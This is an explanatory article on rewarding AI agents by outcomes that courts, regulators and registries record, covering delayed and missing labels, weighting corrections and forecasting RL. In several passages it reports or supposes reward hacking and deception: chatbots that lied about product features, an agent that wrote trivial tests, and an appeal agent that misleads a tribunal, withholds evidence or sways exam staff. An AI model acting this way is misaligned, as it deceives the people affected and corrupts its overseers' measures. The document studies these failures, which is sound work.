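# Training and evaluating AI agents on outcomes recorded by courts, regulators and registries

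## Rewarding an agent by what an institution later records

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, which can include searching, writing, sending messages and running software. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a person or program gives each attempt at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can also come from an official record, which is an institution's entry stating what happened, such as a court judgment, drug approval, conviction or registered death. Developers can use these records to train an agent or only to evaluate it. Records are harder to dispute than a rater's opinion, but they arrive months or years late, cover only some cases and contain errors. The courts, regulators and registries that make them (the recorders) are also open to influence.

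### An agent that prepares benefit appeals

Suppose an agent prepares appeals for people whom the government has refused a disability benefit. It reads the refusal letter, questions the claimant, asks doctors for evidence and drafts the written case. Months later a tribunal rules, and the developer gives the agent a reward of 1 if the ruling favours the claimant and 0 if it does not. Tribunals already expect people to use AI for such work. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada has had a practice direction in force since 9 July 2026, *Using artificial intelligence in appeals at the Social Security Tribunal*, which tells parties that AI could help them research the law or write arguments. It also asks them to disclose their use of AI and warns that AI makes up legal cases.

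In reinforcement learning, the agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, here the weights of a language model. The *state* is the information it has when it chooses. An *episode* is one appeal, from refusal letter to ruling. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which in this example is the single 0 or 1 at the end.

A *policy-gradient* method turns that number into a change in the weights. It first subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of what an appeal of this sort would earn anyway. In April to June 2026, as the UK Ministry of Justice reported in *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 60% of the social security appeals that tribunals cleared at a hearing. With $b = 0.6$, a win counts as +0.4 and a loss as −0.6. Training then moves the weights $\theta$ by

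$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid X)$$

where $\pi_\theta(A \mid X)$ is the probability that the policy takes actions $A$ in case $X$. Everything the agent did in a won appeal becomes slightly more likely, and everything it did in a lost one slightly less, including the parts that had no bearing on the ruling. Good appeals lose and careless ones win, so the method needs many episodes before useful habits stand out.

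A common refinement is to sample several attempts at the same task and use their mean reward as the baseline. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with four forecasts of each event, which is easy because a forecast does not affect the event, so all four can be scored against the same outcome. An agent that files appeals makes one submission per claimant and gets one ruling, so its developer has to estimate the baseline another way.

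### Action, outcome, record and reward

Saying that this agent "gets rewarded for winning benefits for people" conflates four things: what the agent does, what happens to the claimant, what the tribunal records, and the number the developer computes.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the benefit appeal |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | The case as the agent finds it | Refusal letter, medical history |
| $A$ | Action | Questions, evidence requests, the submission |
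| $Y$ | True outcome | 1 if the appeal gets the claimant money that the law entitles them to |
| $Z$ | Official record | The tribunal's ruling |
| $L$ | Record lag, the time from $A$ to $Z$ | Weeks from lodging the appeal to the ruling |
| $R = g(Z)$ | Reward | 1 for a ruling in the claimant's favour, otherwise 0 |

The function $g$ represents the resolver, which reads the record and turns it into a label, and any scoring that follows. The developer cares about $Y$ but can compute only $R$, and the two can disagree. A tribunal can reject someone who qualifies or make an award to someone who does not. The agent can raise both $Z$ and $Y$ by bringing out evidence of a real entitlement, or raise $Z$ alone by persuading the tribunal of something false.

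Sometimes the institution never produces $Z$. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs a disability benefit called Personal Independence Payment, can change its decision in the claimant's favour after the claimant appeals but before the hearing. Officials call such an appeal "lapsed". In *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), DWP reported that 19% of appeals against its initial decisions from 2021 to 2025 lapsed, as did 45% of appeals against award reviews, which are rechecks of an existing award. In all these cases the claimant got a better decision without a tribunal ruling. An agent whose reward depends on a ruling earns nothing for an appeal so strong that the department conceded. If the developer scores the missing ruling as 0, the agent could even learn to withhold its best evidence until the hearing. A developer who knows that appeals can lapse can easily fix this, because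 DWP records lapsed appeals and $g$ can use those records as well as the tribunal's.

Records can also change because an institution changes how it counts. The Ministry of Justice recently changed how it counts appeals that are withdrawn or struck out on the day of a hearing. Some that were counted as closed before the hearing are now counted as closed at one, and the ministry applied the change to its data back to 2023. A resolver that took its labels from that field would relabel some old episodes after the revision.

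The lag $L$ is a random variable whose distribution changes over time. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026), found that social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 in early 2013, while asylum and immigration appeals took 61 weeks, up from 23. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, social security cases closed in the second quarter of 2026 had a mean age of 37 weeks. That average excludes the 129,000 cases still open. At the quarter's pace of 31,000 closures, those would take just over a year to clear, so an appeal lodged that summer could easily wait longer than 37 weeks.

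The *maturity* of a batch of actions of age $t$ is the share of its eventual records that have arrived, $F(t) = P(L \le t \mid L < \infty)$. A lapsed appeal never gets a ruling, so its $L$ is $\infty$.

### Ratings, automatic checks and approval of each step

Developers of language models can use faster rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method in which developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and optimise the language model against the predictions. A rater could judge the draft appeal on the day the agent writes it. But even a rater who knows well what a good appeal looks like has to guess how this one will end, and the agent's own text influences the guess.

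Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much harm it can do to reward an agent before the outcome is known. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A larger language model played the shopper, deciding what to buy and then rating the service. When the rating came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose through training while the shoppers' true utility fell below zero, which on the paper's scale means that shoppers were mostly buying things that lacked a feature they needed. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated shopper saw how the purchase turned out before rating the service, utility rose and ended above zero. The shoppers and purchases were simulated, but the mechanism does not depend on that.

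Liang and colleagues kept the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot had told the shopper, and their argument depends on that independence. A tribunal reads the agent's submission before it rules, so its ruling can depend on what the agent wrote. Their work therefore doesn't straightforwardly support rewarding agents based on tribunal rulings.

An automatic check, such as a unit test that compares a piece of code's output with the right answer, takes seconds, and persuasive wording does not affect its result. However, it covers only what someone could specify beforehand. For an appeal, a program could confirm that each cited decision exists, which would catch the invented cases that worry the Canadian tribunal, but it could not determine whether the panel will believe the claimant.

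Approval of each step relies on an overseer's judgement, at the time, that the step is a good idea. An experienced welfare adviser might score the agent's request for a consultant's letter at the moment the agent sends it, before anyone knows whether the letter helped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made this the basis of a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action at step $i$ that maximises

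$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right]$$

where the discount $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward at the end therefore reaches back to every step that helped to bring it about, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA drops the expectation. It maximises only $r^I_i + r^A_i$, the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how far the step improves future prospects. Whatever foresight training instils then has to make sense to the overseer.

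In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way will not learn excellent strategies that its overseers fail to recognise, and that it can still try to mislead them about a single step.

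Letting the advisers see the rulings before they approve the steps would remove the protection. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depended on outcomes, the agent could again learn multi-step tricks that earned reward for behaviour nobody wanted. A developer has to decide how much of the agent's foresight should come from outcomes and how much from people's expectations of them.

### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

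In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for training agents on outcomes. They object that human raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, which they call "prejudgement", and that an agent trained on such judgements cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. Their examples include exam results, profit, sales, income, economic indicators, health and climate metrics, likes and energy consumption. The choice of signals would depend on the user's goal and be adjusted over time using the user's feedback. For someone who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be their Spanish exam results.

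Only some of these are official records. Exam results are if an exam board issues them, and so are economic indicators published by a statistical office. A firm's profit and income figures are private bookkeeping until it files accounts or a tax return. Heart rate and sleep duration from a wearable device are sensor readings that no institution issues, although a registered death is an official record that could count as a health metric. Likes are entries in a private company's log.

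An agent may game a reward differently when an institution records the outcome than when a device does. A critical reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, notes that an agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is instead a student's Spanish exam result, the exam board's identity checks make that kind of cheating harder, but the agent might find it easier to influence the board's staff than to improve the student's Spanish.

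Silver and Sutton suggest that slow real-world feedback may have a safety benefit. New drugs, for example, still need trials that take time, and such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. This brake works only while developers wait for the recorded outcome, so they weaken it if they train on an earlier signal, such as an adviser's prediction of a ruling.

### Old cases, live cases and evaluation

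A developer's exposure to these problems depends on how it uses the records. Training on old cases is quickest, because the rulings already exist and the agent cannot affect them. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model this way, on events that had already resolved. But old cases can teach a model to predict rulings much more directly than they can teach it to win them, because each ruling followed a human representative's submission and nobody knows how the tribunal would have ruled on the agent's.

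Training on the agent's own cases, as their records arrive, closes that gap. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasting. At 20:00 each day the agent researches questions due to resolve the next day and gives probabilities, and the system stores the whole episode. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Even with a lag of one day, 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues discarded them. With a lag of 37 weeks, each update would concern a policy that the developer had probably replaced by then. A bad habit could also affect real people's appeals for months before the first ruling exposed it. Because the agent's live submissions now determine its reward, training reinforces whatever moves $Z$, by either route.

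A developer can instead use the records only for evaluation, computing $R$ to decide whether to keep the agent but not to update its weights. This removes the direct training pressure, but trying fifty versions and keeping the top scorer restores some of the pressure. Missing records still distort the score. Han and colleagues wait two days before scoring their separate benchmark, so that more questions have answers, and exclude any still unanswered. If slow cases differ from quick ones, a score calculated this way reflects performance only on the quick ones.

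### Importance weighting

In each of these uses the cases with records may differ from the cases the developer wants to learn about. Importance weighting is the standard correction. Each recorded case gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{wanted}}(x)}{p_{\text{recorded}}(x)}$$

so that kinds of case which are too rare among the records count for more. Suppose a developer holds 1,000 tribunal rulings, 800 on initial decisions and 200 on award reviews, and expects the agent's future work to split evenly between the two. The counts are invented, but the win rates are those that DWP reported for hearings on Personal Independence Payment.

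| Case type | Rulings | Wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | 800 | 520 (65%) | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 325 |
| Award review | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | | 725 |

The raw records give a win rate of 68%, and the weighted records give 72.5%, which is the correct rate for an even split. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 200 of the 1,000 rulings now carry half the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is 640 here, so the weighted rulings give an estimate about as precise as one from 640 rulings drawn from the wanted mix.

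The same method applies to actions, with weight $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$. If the agent requested a consultant's letter in 20% of cases under the old policy and would do so in 60% under the new one, each old case with a letter gets weight 3 and each old case without one gets 0.5. The ratios multiply across the steps of an episode. Ten steps at a ratio of 1.5 give a weight of about 58, so in long episodes a few lucky appeals can outweigh all the other cases.

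Weighting also requires some recorded cases of every kind, and it corrects only for differences that the developer has measured. Lapsed appeals, for example, can cause a problem. Close to half of the award-review appeals ended before any hearing. If DWP tends to concede the strongest claims, the 80% win rate comes from the weaker claims that were heard, and reweighting those by type will not account for the conceded ones.

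## How an event becomes an official record

A conceded appeal leaves no ruling, and a case can drop out in several other ways between the refusal letter and the developer's training data. The claimant may never appeal. The tribunal may close the appeal without deciding it, or rule after the developer has trained the model. A clerk may enter the result wrongly. Even after a ruling is recorded correctly and on time, a higher court may overturn it or the institution may revise its data. Some kinds of case are more likely to drop out than others, so the surviving records can misrepresent the events as well as undercount them.

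### Ten thousand card frauds

Card companies have the same problem when they train models to detect fraud. Their usual evidence is the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a disputed payment. In *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, Dhama (2026) imagines a network that handles a million payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent, and follows the fraudulent payments through four gates.

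| Gate | Frauds lost | Frauds left | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment gets approval | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Someone reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 | 67% |
| The report arrives before training | 1,500 | 2,500 | 62.5% |
| The label is correct | about 200 | about 2,300 | 92% |

The existing fraud model blocks the first 4,000, so nobody can confirm they were frauds. Another 2,000 go unreported because the sums are small, the cardholder doesn't notice or the bank absorbs the loss. Most of the late ones are due to cross-border disputes and slow banks. The last 200 are mislabeled, for example because a bank settled a real fraud as a merchant's mistake. The counts are illustrative, but Dhama works at Mastercard and presumably knows which gates matter.

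A model trained on what remains would be learning from data with a fraud rate of about 0.24%, when the true rate is 1%. Dhama gets that figure by dividing the 2,300 correct labels by roughly 960,000 payments, which treats every payment without a report as legitimate. Real systems do this too. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft database that set each purchase's fraud flag to "False" by default and changed it only if a chargeback arrived, so for weeks an undetected fraud looked identical to an honest purchase.

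### Correcting for the gates

Dhama writes the probability that a case of kind $x$ yields a label in time as a product:

$$q(x) = e(x)\,r(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $e$ is the probability that the payment is approved, $r$ the probability that someone then reports it, and $p$ the probability that the report arrives before training. Each probability is conditional on the case having passed the earlier gates. In the example, $q = 0.6 \times 0.667 \times 0.625 = 0.25$, so each recorded fraud represents four actual frauds, and 2,500 records imply 10,000 frauds. This is importance weighting again, with weight $1/q$.

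Gate probabilities vary by case, so the weights must too. In one of Dhama's examples, a payment has gate probabilities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, which would give a recorded fraud of that kind a weight of 1.7. In another, a small payment at a bank that rarely reports small frauds has probabilities of 0.85, 0.25 and 0.90, for a weight of 5.2. The weights become unreliable when the developer has little data. For example, a regional bank with 500 payments a month might appear to report only 15% of its frauds, which implies a reporting weight of 6.7. Dhama pulls such estimates towards the network's average, more strongly for smaller banks. If the average is 60%, the bank's estimate might rise to 45%, which would lower its weight to 2.2.

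The estimator also uses a prediction, so that it does not rest on the weights alone. In its simplest form, each case gets the value

$$U = f(X) + \frac{O}{q(X)}\bigl(Z - f(X)\bigr)$$

where $f(X)$ is a model's prediction of the outcome, $Z$ is the record, and $O$ is 1 if the record has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. A case without a record gets the prediction. A case with one gets the prediction plus the prediction's error, scaled up to speak for similar cases that left no record.

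Suppose a developer predicts that 60% of appeals will succeed, the true figure is 70%, and half of the rulings have arrived. Out of 100 appeals, the 50 without a ruling each count as 0.6. The 35 recorded wins each count as $0.6 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.4$, and the 15 recorded losses each count as $0.6 - 0.6/0.5 = -0.6$. The total is $30 + 49 - 9 = 70$, which is correct even though the prediction was wrong. The total is also 70 if the prediction is correct at 0.7 but $q$, the probability that a ruling has arrived, is set at 0.25 instead of 0.5. Statisticians call this tolerance of either error double robustness. Individual values can fall below 0 or above 1, so they are useful for estimating totals but of little use for judging a single appeal.

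Dhama's full version does this separately at each gate. That helps when a bank knows its own approval rule and has good data on delays but cannot model who reports fraud. The estimator can then rely on a prediction at the reporting gate and on the known probabilities at the other two.

Wrong labels need another step. Let $\varepsilon_{01}$ be the probability that a recorded label says fraud when the payment was honest, and $\varepsilon_{10}$ the probability that it says honest when the payment was a fraud. The corrected record is

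$$Z' = \frac{Z - \varepsilon_{01}}{1 - \varepsilon_{10} - \varepsilon_{01}}$$

Dhama suggests that $\varepsilon_{01}$ is typically 5–15% and $\varepsilon_{10}$ 3–8%. If they are 10% and 5%, a "fraud" label counts as 1.06 and an "honest" label as −0.12, and the variance from the labels grows by 38%. The developer has to get the error rates from another source, such as an independent investigation of a sample of cases.

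Like any weighting, this needs some recorded cases of every kind, so it cannot recover outcomes for a type of merchant whose payments a bank always blocks. It also assumes that, among cases that look alike to the developer, passing a gate does not depend on the true outcome. This assumption fails if a bank has private alerts about an account and so declines more of the real frauds, in which case the estimator will understate fraud among declined payments. If banks settle obvious frauds faster than ambiguous ones, the estimator will give too much weight to the obvious ones.

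Card fraud fits that last assumption badly at the reporting gate, because people dispute payments mostly because of fraud, so whether a payment is reported depends heavily on the outcome. The estimator is better suited to a tribunal, which rules on losing appeals as well as winning ones. Where only one outcome leaves a record, as with chargebacks or convictions, a developer can still divide the number of records by $q$, but $q$ must be the probability that a *fraud* produces a record. The result must also be expressed as a share of all payments. The calculation from 2,500 to 10,000 worked this way.

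Dhama proves the estimator's properties mathematically but does not test it on real payments. Such a test would have to be indirect, because nobody knows the true labels. One that Dhama recommends is to repeat the estimate with different waiting times. If the correction for delay works, the estimate should barely change.

### Selective labels and bail

The declined payments are an example of *selective labels*, in which someone's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The standard example is bail, where a judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others, and a developer wants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody can know whether the detained defendants would have appeared. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017. It explains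 that a model trained on released defendants learns how likely someone is to appear given that a judge already thought them safe enough to release, rather than how likely defendants in general are to appear.

Even when a record exists, it can be misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants almost always appear in court, because the authorities bring them. A dataset that records court appearances would therefore show excellent attendance for the people whom judges trusted least. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as past bail decisions censoring the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

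Weighting fixes this only if the developer knows everything relevant that the judge knew. In an invented example, a judge meets 100 defendants whose files look identical, releases the 40 who seem reliable and detains the other 60. Four of the 40 miss their court date, and 30 of the 60 would have missed theirs if released. The true rate is 34%, but the records show 10% because they cover only the 40 released. Weighting each released defendant by 100/40 scales the 4 missed dates up to 10 out of 100, so the estimate is still 10%.

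Comparing judges can help estimate how often some detained defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 40, of whom 4 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 60, of whom 10 miss court. If the lenient judge releases the same sort of people as the strict one plus 20 more, those 20 account for the 6 additional failures, a rate of 30%. This method can't estimate the rate for defendants whom no judge would release. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

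An agent that prepares appeals could create selective labels itself. If it advises some claimants not to appeal and they follow that advice, there will be no ruling to check it against. A random experiment would be unacceptable with murder suspects, but here the developer could have the agent take on a random sample of the cases it would have turned away, even though some of those appeals would be hopeless.

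### How long courts and tribunals take

Most of the delay in these systems comes before the decision, and many cases end without one. In the county courts of England and Wales, which handle most civil claims, the median small claim that went to trial in April to June 2026 had taken 41 weeks, and the median larger claim 55.9 weeks, the Law Gazette reported. Very few claims reach trial. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) gives 571,250 new claims for the quarter, and the courts held about 12,000 trials, around 2% of that number. Of the 368,000 judgments they issued, 94% were default judgments, which a claimant can get when the defendant does not respond.

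Suppose an agent files debt claims and earns a reward for each judgment. Nearly all of its early rewards would come from cases where the defendant never answered, and those judgments are weak evidence that the debt was real. Judgments in contested cases, where the quality of the agent's evidence and argument would matter most, would come about a year later and be far fewer.

*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that immigration appeals closed in April to June 2026 took a mean of 65 weeks to clear, 13 weeks longer than a year before. Judges decided only 45% of them. Another 29% were withdrawn, 17% failed because nobody paid the fee, and 9% were invalid or too late. Withdrawal can mean either that the appellant gave up or that the Home Office dropped the decision under appeal. The share that failed over unpaid fees was 9% a year earlier, so an agent's success rate could have fallen even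 if its work hadn't changed.

Waiting times also vary widely within a single institution, such as Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions on matters from child support to visas (caseload report for July 2026, ART (2026), hereafter ART).

| Type of case | Finalised within 12 months | Median time | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 27 weeks | 25% |
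| Graduate and training visas | 80% | 30 weeks | 76% |
| Study visas | 36% | 70 weeks | 48% |
| Family and partner visas | 32% | 116 weeks | 71% |

An agent that lodges 100 general cases and 100 family-visa cases, and performs like the average applicant, would have a success rate of 48% once all 200 cases finish. If its developer scores it after 12 months, only 88 general and 32 family cases will have finished, with about 22 and 23 successes, for a success rate of 37%. The developer would underrate the agent by 11 percentage points, and would underrate it most on the type of case where it does best.

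Weights of 1/0.88 and 1/0.32 would correct this, as long as the slow and fast cases within each type succeed equally often. But the corrected estimate is noisier than it would be if both types had the average maturity of 60%. The mean of $1/p$ across the two types is 2.13 instead of 1.67, so the main component of the estimate's variance is about 28% larger. Dhama proves that uneven delay always increases the variance in this way, and adds that a fraudster who knows which payments get their labels slowest can concentrate on those without knowing anything about the fraud model. When labels are merely late, statistical methods can do more than reweight the finished ones, but they also need good estimates of delay for each kind of case.

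### Reoffending in England and Wales

Some outcomes take a long time to record because of how they are defined. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) counts a person as a reoffender if they commit an offence within one year of leaving prison, receiving a non-custodial sentence or receiving a caution. The new offence must also lead to a conviction or caution within that year or the following six months. Someone who left prison on 1 July 2024 could therefore enter the count as late as the start of 2026. The ministry took its copy of the Police National Computer, the database of criminal records, on 1 May 2026 and published the results on 30 July, 25 months after that person left prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) gives a reoffending rate of 29.9% for that quarter's group, or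 about 26,000 of 87,000 people.

That figure omits a lot of crime. Police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while a survey of victims estimated 9.6 million, even though the survey leaves out some types of crime that the police record. A recorded offence counts only if it ends in a conviction or caution. The measure also excludes breaches of court orders, and it can miss benefit fraud, because the Department for Work and Pensions prosecutes those cases and the database depends mainly on the police. Statisticians also have to match each person in the prison and probation data to the right criminal record. They try thirteen combinations of names, dates of birth and reference numbers, and drop anyone they can't match. The share of people they matched to both a record and the original offence ranged from 50% to 90% between 2000 and 2012, and was over 90% in late 2016.

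The six-month wait makes the measure sensitive to how fast the courts work. If someone offends in the eleventh month and the court convicts them a year later, the statistics show no reoffence. The Ministry of Justice puts the average wait in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, at over 255 days, which is longer than six months. The Crown Court's open caseload rose from 74,016 at the end of 2024 to 80,098 at the end of 2025 (Ministry of Justice, 2026). The Ministry acknowledges that the backlog pushes some convictions outside the window, and that faster courts may raise the measured reoffending rate. The effect is smaller than the Crown Court waits might suggest, because offences early in the follow-up year have up to 18 months to reach a conviction and most criminal cases never go to the Crown Court.

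The pandemic allows a rough check. In the quarterly series in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice in numbers* (2026), the rate falls from 28.1% for people who entered in October to December 2018 to 26.7% for those who entered in January to March 2019. The later group's follow-up year ended between January and March 2020, almost entirely before England's first lockdown on 23 March, so the lockdown can have prevented little of their offending. But it did disrupt the six months in which courts could convict them. Much of the 1.4-point drop probably came from this disruption, although the rate was already drifting down and the groups may have differed in other ways.

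Later groups are harder to interpret. The rate was 23.1% for people who entered at the end of 2020, when lockdowns affected both crime and the courts, and has since risen to 29.9%. The courts' recovery explains some of the rise, but the government also released prisoners early and reduced probation supervision. The ministry says it can't separate these effects.

An agent that supported people after prison and was rewarded for each one with no proven reoffence would have received more reward while the courts were closed. A baseline from similar people released in the same quarter would remove much of that distortion, since both groups face the same courts, but a fixed baseline from an earlier year would remove none of it. The government once used the same measure to help set payments to probation companies, so errors of this size could also affect real payments.

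### Appeals, revisions and when to pay

Published figures may change. For April to June 2025, the Ministry of Justice first reported 512,000 county court claims and 12,000 trials. A year later, Legal Futures gave the claims figure for that quarter as 513,780. The trial count changed more. The Law Gazette described the 12,000 trials in April to June 2026 as a fall of 10%, which implies around 13,000 in the same quarter of 2025, though rounding hides the exact size of the revision. Comparing the two first-published counts suggests no change, while the official comparison of a new count with a revised, year-old one suggests a sizeable fall. If the extra trials for 2025 were late entries, the 2026 count will grow as well and some of the fall will disappear.

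Until 2026, the published counts of closed benefit appeals left out some from the Cardiff region, although the claimants had received their decisions. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* has now added the missing appeals to the counts from April 2023 onward. The omission would not have affected rewards based on the rulings in an agent's own cases, but a developer who took a baseline from the national win rate would have used an incomplete figure for up to three years.

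Appeals can reverse the decision itself. In Britain, either side can challenge an employment tribunal's ruling at the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which received 1,800 appeals in 2025/26. Appeals that reach a final hearing often succeed, and the tribunal dismissed only 47% of them. But few cases get that far, given that employment tribunals closed 10,000 claims in April to June 2026 alone.

The measured reoffending rate also depends on how long people are followed. The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* followed people who entered the statistics in 2016/17 for up to seven years, always allowing a further six months for convictions.

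| Follow-up | All offenders | Adults, original offence robbery | Adults, original offence fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 14.0% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| One year | 29.4% | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Seven years | 53.2% | 72.6% | 37.5% |

The robbery and fraud groups have nearly the same rate at three months, but by seven years one rate is almost double the other. The ministry uses one year as a compromise because it captures a broad range of offences and still allows fairly prompt reporting. Results from shorter periods over-represent prolific offenders and depend more on how fast police and courts work. The one-year figure in this analysis differs from the one first published because the police database had since changed.

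So no date makes a record final in every sense, and a developer has to choose which date to use. The obvious test is how often records change after that date. Suppose that 5% of rulings are later reversed at random, at the same rate whichever side won. Training on the first ruling then shrinks the expected difference in reward between a good action and a bad one by 10%, since $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$. The developer would need about 23% more cases to compensate, which is usually easier than waiting another year.

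That calculation fails if reversals depend on what the agent did. An agent might discover an argument that tribunals accept but appeal judges reliably reject. Training on first rulings would then reward the argument every time, and adding more cases would reinforce the habit. A developer can look for this by checking whether reversals in older cases, where the appeals have finished, cluster around particular arguments or types of evidence. If they do, the developer should withhold the reward until the appeal is decided. Otherwise, the developer can probably train on the first ruling, even if it isn't legally final.

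A funder can pay part of a fee on the first ruling, hold back the rest until the time for appeal has passed, and reclaim any overpayment. A developer cannot undo an update to a model's weights as easily, because later training builds on it. If the developer saves each episode with the version of the record that determined its reward, it can at least find the updates that an error affected and, if the error is serious enough, retrain from an earlier copy of the model.

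## Training on past cases whose records are complete

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on cases that have already ended. The developer picks a past date, gives the model only what people could have known then, asks for an answer and immediately scores it against the record. This suits forecasting better than learning to act.

### How to train a forecaster on old news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-32B to forecast events in the news. The method has five steps.

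1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and use it to generate a yes-or-no question about something that should resolve later.
2. Have a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decide whether the event happened. This is the resolver. Its weights stay fixed and it never sees the forecasts, so the model in training can't influence it. Discard the question if the resolver can't answer with high confidence.
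3. Give the model in training (the predictor) the question and articles from before the cutoff, leaving out any article without a clear date.
4. Sample four answers from the predictor, each a passage of reasoning that ends in a probability $p$ between 0.001 and 0.999.
5. Score each answer, subtract the mean score of the four, and update the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

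The reward in the last step is the log score,

$$R = z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the resolver found that the event happened and 0 if it found that it didn't. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor maximises its expected reward by stating its true belief. A group of four invented forecasts shows how this works. The "advantage" is a forecast's score minus the group mean, which is −0.66 if the event happens and −0.89 if it doesn't.

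| Forecast | Score if it happens | Advantage | Score if it doesn't | Advantage | Average advantage if 60% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.43 | −1.61 | −0.72 | −0.03 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.15 | −0.92 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.04 | −0.69 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 30% | −1.20 | −0.55 | −0.36 | +0.54 | −0.11 |

If the event happens, training most strongly reinforces the 80% forecast and all the reasoning behind it. That may be a mistake, since a single event can't show whether 80% was too high. Over many similar events the errors cancel, and the 60% forecast scores better on average.

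The standard version of this algorithm, GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, this would change the 80% forecast's average advantage from −0.03 to +0.11, so training would reinforce overconfidence. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had this problem with a smaller model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both.

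That earlier work used the negative of the Brier score as its reward. The Brier score is $(p-z)^2$, so lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes extreme errors much less than the log score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A developer who wants to discourage near-certainty might therefore prefer the log score, at the risk that a few wrong labels from the resolver dominate an update.

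### Gains in accuracy and calibration

Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions with cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the model on 500 questions generated in the same way as the training questions and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all from February 2025 onwards. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen.

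| | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. But before training, its average log score on Metaculus was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Some of the gain must have come from reducing its overconfidence, which is useful but doesn't require much knowledge of the events.

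The model in the 2025 study had 14 billion parameters and trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, plus 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, its Brier score was 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. The model scored 0.215 before this training, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202. The improvement was smaller than in *Future-as-Label* despite about twenty times as many training questions, but the models and tests differ too much to show which method is better.

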